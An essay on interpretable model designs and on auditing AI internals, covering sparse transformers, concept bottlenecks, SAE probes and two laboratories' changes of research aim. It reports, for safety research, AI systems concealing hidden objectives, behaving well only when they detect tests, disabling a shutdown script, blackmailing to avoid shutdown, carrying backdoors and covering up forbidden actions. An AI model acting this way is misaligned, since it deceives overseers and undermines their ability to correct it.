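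*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same position. One of its examples comes from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US government's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. For such decisions, the paper recommends always aiming for an interpretable model that is as accurate as the opaque one, and says most people never try.

The evidence that readable models can be accurate comes mainly from tables whose columns already have meanings. In one of Rudin's examples, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predict whether someone will be arrested again within two years. On data from several thousand people in one Florida county, the rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some US courts use. This is a strong argument for using readable rules when a court has a table of that kind, but nobody has found a short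 list of rules for tasks such as writing an essay.

Four later designs try to make more capable systems readable. OpenAI has trained transformers with very few connections. The start-up Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a language model that computes its output partly from named concepts. Researchers at Google DeepMind used a language model to write a program that simulates a game. Scientist AI, still mostly a proposal, would answer questions by weighing explicit theories about the world.

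| Design | Variables with meanings fixed in advance | Variables left free | Can information bypass the named variables? | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers (built, small) | none | all | there are none to bypass | 100 to 1,000 times more computing power for the same ability |
| Steerling-8B (built) | 33,732 | 101,196 | yes | small loss in tests on smaller models |
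| Code world models (built, for games) | a few standard functions | the rest of the program | no | better play than a language model choosing moves directly |
| Scientist AI (in development) | depends on its theories | depends on its theories | possibly | not yet measured |

### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the weights furthest from zero in each table and set the others to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so a neuron that would normally have 2,000 incoming connections would have about two. This discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

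They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text in the code with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still gave the right answer a probability of about 86% when they fixed the rest of the network at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense transformers that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full network severely damaged the network's performance on that task.

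The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A detector neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while a type neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the type neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or, if it contains another list, two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, and the researchers realised that this should make it fail on long lists. For example, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single open bracket among 10. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is much better evidence than a plausible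 label, because the researchers used their explanation to predict an error that nobody had been looking for.

However, the researchers chose the three circuits they studied in detail partly because they were simple, and each took about a day of work. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that their description omits have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

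*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of a weight-sparse transformer's nonzero weights one at a time, which is not true of dense models. This partly answers the old complaint that nobody can learn much from a neural network's weights. But at one minute per weight, reading 10 million nonzero weights would still take about 83 person-years.

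The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they don't expect the method to produce models as capable as the best dense ones. For a given number of nonzero weights, a larger network was both more capable and easier to interpret, so size itself did not make these models hard to read.

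A sparse model might also help explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small translators between their activations. They changed a channel in the sparse model that encodes the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to use the other type. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect, and they describe both results as preliminary.

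### Predictions that pass through named concepts

Sparse training makes a network simpler but doesn't determine what any of its variables mean. In a concept bottleneck model, the designers choose a list of named concepts in advance. The model first estimates a value for each concept, then calculates its answer from those values alone. For a film review, the concepts might be "praises the acting" and "finds the plot dull", and the answer might be the number of stars.

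The list may omit something the task requires. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that such models often lose accuracy because of such omissions, and that some designs add a second path for information the list leaves out.

The approach has worked on fairly narrow tasks. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built versions for classifying and generating text, and their classifiers were about as good as ordinary ones. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) describes models with up to 3 billion parameters and over 700 concepts, which predicted protein sequences about as well as standard models. But the approach requires training data already labelled with the concepts, and the huge collections of text used to train general language models had no such labels.

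*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guide Labs created the labels for Steerling-8B. Guide Labs fixed their meanings before training, but software wrote most of the names. A language model first wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages. Software then grouped the tags into roughly 33,600 subjects, and the researchers added about 130 labels for tone and other attributes. Finally, a smaller model applied the labels to 11 billion passages.

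People found the automatic names reasonable. In a test of 34 concepts, they saw the words most typical of each concept and rated possible names for it from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less. But the test covered only the labels in the training data, so it doesn't show that the model's variables have the same meanings.

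Another experiment shows how easily those meanings can drift. During training, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's own estimates of the concepts with the correct labels. In a smaller model, they phased out the labels completely. A language model rated how well each concept's name matched the words that the concept promoted. The score stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when they kept using the labels half of the time. The two versions predicted text equally well, so measuring performance alone would not have revealed the difference. For Steerling itself, they phased out the labels only in a later stage of training, and the score was 3.77.

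The other 101,196 concepts, three quarters of the total, have no meanings fixed in advance. Guide Labs looked for their meanings after training, and its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50. These concepts need the same tests as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

### What the concepts leave out

Steerling's concepts come in at the end of the network, after 32 layers of ordinary transformer. The last layer produces a list of numbers, h, which the model splits into three parts:

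h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The model's score for each possible next token is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits exactly into contributions from the same three parts. A user can see how much each concept raised or lowered a token's score. The model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts per token, and reading 160 labels takes about 27 minutes at ten seconds each. But the calculation doesn't show how the 32 layers computed those concepts, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

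The residual is the part of h that the concepts don't account for, so the three parts always add up to h. In ordinary use, the model therefore gives exactly the same output as it would if h went straight to the final step. The "bottleneck" affects what the model learns, partly because training sometimes removes the residual, but it doesn't block any information.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier, stricter version with no residual, in which every prediction had to go through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in a model of about a billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, the model scored about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. Guessing would score 25%, so removing the residual eliminated almost half of the model's improvement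 over guessing.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the finished model, reports that removing the model's residual only slightly affects its scores on several benchmarks. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because this model had the residual for most of its training, and many benchmarks only require choosing among a few given answers.

Guide Labs also measures how much of each score comes from the concepts:

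concept contribution = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

The concept contribution averaged about 88% before the model learned to follow instructions and 89% afterwards. But this measure combines named and unnamed concepts, so the named ones could account for very little of the total. It also ignores whether contributions cancel out. If the named concepts add 5 to a score, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 2, the concept contribution is 83%, even though the final score of 2 equals the residual's contribution.

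### What named concepts cost

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, but training them took 2 to 16 times more computing power. After training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6% on another set of benchmarks, compared with 27.9% to 55.4% for five similar models. All of these models are far behind the best current ones. They differ in their training data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the concepts' effect on performance.

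A fairer test compares pairs of models that differ only in whether they have the concept module. Ismail and colleagues ran this comparison at three model sizes and found that the gap in benchmark scores was small, especially for larger models. Madsen and colleagues found a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with computing power.

These pairs were much smaller than Steerling, though, and extrapolating from them is hard. In one family of models, the fitted curves imply that with unlimited computing power, the version with concepts would predict text much better than the version without (a loss of 1.19 compared with 1.86). This is hard to believe, and the margins of error are wide. A likely reason for this result is that the smallest models did unusually badly with so many concepts, which makes the improvement with size look too steep.

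The number of extra parameters also depends on the number of concepts. Each named concept needs one list of 4,096 numbers to detect it and another to represent it, which comes to about 276 million numbers for all 33,732. A million named concepts would need about 8.2 billion, roughly as many parameters as Steerling has in total. Madsen and colleagues want to reach millions of concepts, and they already use a compressed format for the unnamed ones. In a smaller model, this format reduced the concepts' contribution from about 90% to 80%, so the residual mattered more.

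### Programs that simulate a game

Another option is to use an opaque language model to write a readable model. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) give a language model the rules of a game and records of some matches, and it writes a Python program that simulates the game. A conventional planning algorithm then uses the program to look ahead and choose moves. The program can list every legal move, and anyone can read or test it. According to *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), the program and planner together played a set of new board games better than the language model did when it chose moves directly.

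The designers fix the meanings of some parts in advance. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions that each program must contain, such as those that return the legal moves, the result of a move and what each player can see. The language model generates the other variables and their names. A name could still be misleading, but the planner uses only the program, so no information can bypass the code.

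Games with hidden information also have latent variables, such as the cards in an opponent's hand. A program for these games needs a function that generates complete histories of the game consistent with what one player has seen. If the opponent holds an ace in 250 out of 1,000 such histories, the program's estimate of the probability of an ace is 25%. This is the correct posterior only if the function generates each history in proportion to its probability given what the player has seen. Suppose the opponent has just made a large bet, which players do more often with an ace. A function that deals the unseen cards at random would not account for this evidence.

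Researchers usually check a program by comparing its predictions with what happens in randomly played games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* shows that a program can do well on this test and still be inadequate for playing the game, for example because it gets a rare rule wrong. If a rule applies to one random move in 10,000, a test of 1,000 moves has about a 10% chance of including it, but a good opponent might use the rule in every match. Someone reading the code could notice the error, which gives programs an advantage over neural networks.

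These programs are readable partly because games have few rules, and people have usually written them down already. Nobody has written down the rules for everything a language model can discuss.

### Weighing theories about the world

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system called Scientist AI that would apply a similar idea to the world in general. Its world model would generate causal theories to explain what people have observed, and a second part would use those theories to calculate the probabilities of answers to questions. Its designers expect it to be safer than an AI that acts in the world because it would have no goals of its own and would only answer questions.

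The calculation would be Bayesian, with the theories as latent variables:

P(answer | data) = P(answer | theory 1) × P(theory 1 | data) + P(answer | theory 2) × P(theory 2 | data) + …

Suppose someone asks whether a new chemical is harmful, and there are three theories about how it works.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
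| B | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Total | 100% | | 12.6% |

Theory C is the least likely but accounts for most of the risk, so a user would know what to investigate next. Few neural networks offer an explanation this clear.

In practice, there would be too many theories to list, so neural networks would have to propose them and estimate their probabilities. According to *AI and World Models* (2026), Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks for both parts of the system. If the network failed to propose theory C, the estimated risk would fall to 4%, and the table would look just as convincing. PHIL has a similar weakness because it permanently ignores clusters that a rough first estimate rules out. The network might also base a theory's probability on something that none of the theories mentions, which would be another way for information to bypass the readable part.

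*AI and World Models* suggests checking chains of Bayesian reasoning by recalculating them in several ways with random samples. This could catch arithmetic mistakes, but it wouldn't reveal a theory that nobody had proposed. People would also need to be able to read the theories, and a theory detailed enough to describe much of the world might be as long and hard to follow as the programs Byrnes imagined.

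Scientist AI is still in development at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. In July, LawZero announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate Scientist AI's core components (LawZero, July 2026).

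## What has reading internals achieved without full understanding?

The most capable AI systems are still opaque neural networks, and people already have to decide how far to trust them. Another test of whether a network's latent variables are meaningful is therefore whether people can use them to do something better than they could with simpler methods. The answer varies by task.

| Task | Example of a question | What counts as success |
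|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is this user asking for help with something harmful? | few errors, compared with cheaper methods |
| Discovery | Is the model doing something nobody has thought to check? | at least one real find |
| Ruling out | Can we be sure that the model has no hidden goal? | a search that would have found the goal if it existed |

The same method can be good enough for one task and useless for another. An investigator looking for leads may still find it useful if nine out of ten are false, but it can't be used to rule out a hidden goal if it misses nine out of ten of them.

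### Detecting something already specified

The usual tool for detection is a linear probe, which works like the spam filter but uses a layer's activations instead of word counts. Training it requires labelled examples but no dictionary of features.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared linear probes with detectors built from the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Both had to recognise users with harmful intentions, even when a jailbreak disguised the request. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as one that only asked the model to count the words in a harmful request. The researchers trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with new jailbreaks. They expected a detector that used only a few features to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns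 in the training data.

They found instead that the linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, it scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. No single SAE feature could properly separate even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

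One reason is that the SAE loses information. When the researchers fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so testing only on familiar prompts would have missed most of the loss. The researchers couldn't tell whether the SAE had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or the model has no such concept and the probe had combined many others.

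Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar failure in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which tested SAEs on 113 detection tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The tests included cases with few examples or unreliable labels, where the researchers expected SAEs to help. SAEs sometimes won on a single task, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe being repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong simple method to compare with.

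Neurons have done somewhat better in a test where the detector had no labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons in open models, based on the passages that activate them, their automatically generated descriptions and the concepts they add to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were also about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

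A company that has thousands of examples of some kind of misuse should probably train a classifier. Neurons are more useful for a new kind of misuse that someone can describe but has few examples of.

### Finding something nobody was looking for

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that the negative results come from using SAEs for detection and steering, where a person supplies the concept, and that SAEs are better suited to discovery, where the concept is what researchers are trying to find. For example, researchers who don't know what makes people click on a headline can't collect labelled examples of it. An SAE trained on headlines gives them a list of candidates, such as protests, economic inequality and cats, and they can then check which ones predict clicks.

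When researchers test a long list of candidate features, some may pass by chance. If a million features had nothing to do with clicks, about 50,000 would still pass a test that each had a 1 in 20 chance of passing. Researchers therefore have to retest any promising feature on new data.

The DeepMind study supports the distinction. While building their detectors, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts in their training data contained questions, so a detector could have done well by learning punctuation. They corrected this and similar flaws before the final comparison, so the linear probe's excellent score was partly due to the SAE.

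But simpler methods can lead to discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. Movva also led the headline study that Peng, Movva and colleagues use as one of their two main successes, so the argument needs support from people with less stake in it.

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring system used in training would reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, using methods that included SAEs, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

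This shows that people can find a hidden objective without understanding the whole network, but it's weaker evidence for SAEs. The successful teams had training data in which a small fraction of the documents openly discussed the behaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) note in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that some solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate search for documents by meaning, and that an ordinary search by meaning was a good baseline. They doubt that the same approach would work on a real hidden goal, because such documents might not exist.

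Later methods depend less on the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models in place of a dictionary. One turns a layer's activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. In automated audits of a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with this tool did better than those without it, and they could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

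Anthropic also used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The descriptions need checking because training rewards the two models only for rebuilding the activations, not for writing true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their main cases with independent methods. The method also changes the problem of scale, since a reader gets a paragraph about one moment instead of labels for millions of features.

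Shone and Dunlap instead compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had added, including backdoors, which make a model behave differently when a secret trigger appears. The method works only if the auditor has both versions of the model.

A model's written reasoning can sometimes explain its behaviour without any examination of its internals. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro learned while solving a series of maths problems that it would soon be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like an attempt at self-preservation. Nanda and colleagues read the model's written reasoning, which showed confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they added an instruction that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.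 Researchers should therefore also compare any discovery credited to reading internals with what they could learn from the model's own words.

### Ruling something out

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model represents some dangerous concept, searches a dictionary for it and finds nothing. How much this should lower the auditor's estimate depends on how likely the search was to find the concept if it was there. The table applies Bayes' rule, assuming the search never gives a false alarm.

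| Chance of finding the concept if it is there | Chance that it is there after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 8% | 9.3% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The 60% is roughly the share of London boroughs that had a feature in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The 8% is about what Korznikov and colleagues measured for most SAE designs on artificial data. At an 8% success rate, an auditor learns almost nothing from a failed search. For a concept such as a hidden goal, nobody knows which row applies, because measuring the success rate requires knowing what the model contains.

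Reading every label wouldn't solve this, because the concept may be in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Nanda and colleagues report that larger SAEs pick up new concepts that smaller ones left in this reconstruction error, so at least some of the error is not noise. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) adds that studying a circuit requires SAEs in several layers at once, which may lose even more information.

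A search can miss the relevant feature even when it exists, because several features may have nearly the same label and only one of them may affect the behaviour. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give the example of a model that answers "Green" when asked the colour of grass. Two features that were active on this question seemed to stand for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature turned out to be about the colour codes used in web pages, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question was about the code for green.

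They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activate each feature. Its score improved to 0.355 when it was given information about what each feature affects later in the network and which words it promotes, but this is still far from reliable.

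The same problem arose with a more serious behaviour. Goel and colleagues tested several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, in a scenario where the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Strengthening one feature made the model resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others had no effect. An auditor who tested only one of the others might have wrongly concluded that desperation plays no part in this behaviour.

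Reading a model's internals is better at disproving a claim that something is absent than at proving it. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, then check that it can no longer answer questions about it. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had unlearned knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining neurons helped to show how. One such finding is enough to refute a claim of absence, but if they had found nothing, the knowledge might still have been there in a form they had missed.

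A probe can support a narrower negative claim. If it catches 99% of harmful requests in realistic tests, its failure to flag a similar request is good evidence that the request is harmless. But this may not hold for cases unlike those tested. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that responds only when a model openly decides to lie. It could get a perfect score on a test made of such cases and still miss subtler deception.

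Bayesian networks have a version of the same limit, since a doctor can't use QMR-DT to rule out a disease that it doesn't include.

### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, then made them a lower priority after the results on harmful prompts and similar findings elsewhere. In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim in favour of what Nanda and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability.

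The researchers now think they measured the wrong thing in 2024. They had tried to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful. They recommend choosing a task with a measurable result, such as finding a hidden goal in a test model, and trying the simplest methods first. They were also disappointed by the field's progress on full understanding. Most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that matters most today, which is large models acting as agents and reasoning at length.

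Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one, but it was not perfectly safe. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations that represented being in a test. When they subtracted this direction during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

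They did this with very little understanding of how the model recognised a test, and SAE features worked no better than the simple direction. If the direction also contained something related to misalignment, subtracting the direction may have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but list it as something to check.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey gives mostly practical reasons for it. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Interpretability can also help catch such behaviour during training and use, and predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

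Lindsey also worries that people will learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The simpler method that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown may therefore work less well on newer models, which would make internal methods more valuable even if they don't improve.

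### The case for continuing

Leo Gao, who worked on the GPT-4 dictionary and the transformers with few connections, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that the field is still making progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. For example, studying the bracket-counting circuit led researchers to discover an unexpected mistake.

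One reader of the DeepMind post objected that the most important discoveries are almost impossible to plan, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, least of all within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be right, and say members of their team disagree about how much open-ended research to do. They want some researchers to continue with it, but think too many already prefer it.

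Cammarata replies that if the dictionary features learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the wrong units, the failures of SAEs don't count against reading a network's neurons directly. Cammarata also reports that neurons are about as readable in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, as in smaller ones.

The results on harmful text only partly support this, since neurons still usually performed worse than trained classifiers. But the idea has attracted interest outside Goodfire. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026), OpenAI discussed buying the company or forming a partnership with it, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

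### Incoherent, or only slow and costly?

The two laboratories' decisions don't show that full transparency is an incoherent goal. Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time and investment. But they want results within about ten years, and especially value work that would be useful if very powerful AI arrives in two to five years. Lindsey's reasons are also largely about urgency, since a company that has to explain an incident this month can't wait for a complete theory, even if one is possible.

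Whether the goal is achievable depends on what it means. A reply to Gao's post considers a person who could answer any question about an AI system without handing the question to another system. The reply calls this unattainable because the world is very detailed, the AI has absorbed much of that detail, and no person could hold it all. This argument resembles the one from compression, and it was just as true before either laboratory changed course. The reply then considers a weaker goal, in which a person could answer any specific question given a lot of time. The laboratories' experience doesn't show that this is impossible, but they have found that it takes a lot of resources.

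Some of the obstacles may remain even with more time. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the removed part did. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks combine a readable structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, with a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Nearly all the successes so far involve the readable structure. If the rest has no simpler description, further work would lengthen the explanation without completing it. Nanda and colleagues are willing to leave the messy part unexplained, or to look for a limit on how much it can matter, but nobody has yet found a way to establish such a limit for a large language model.
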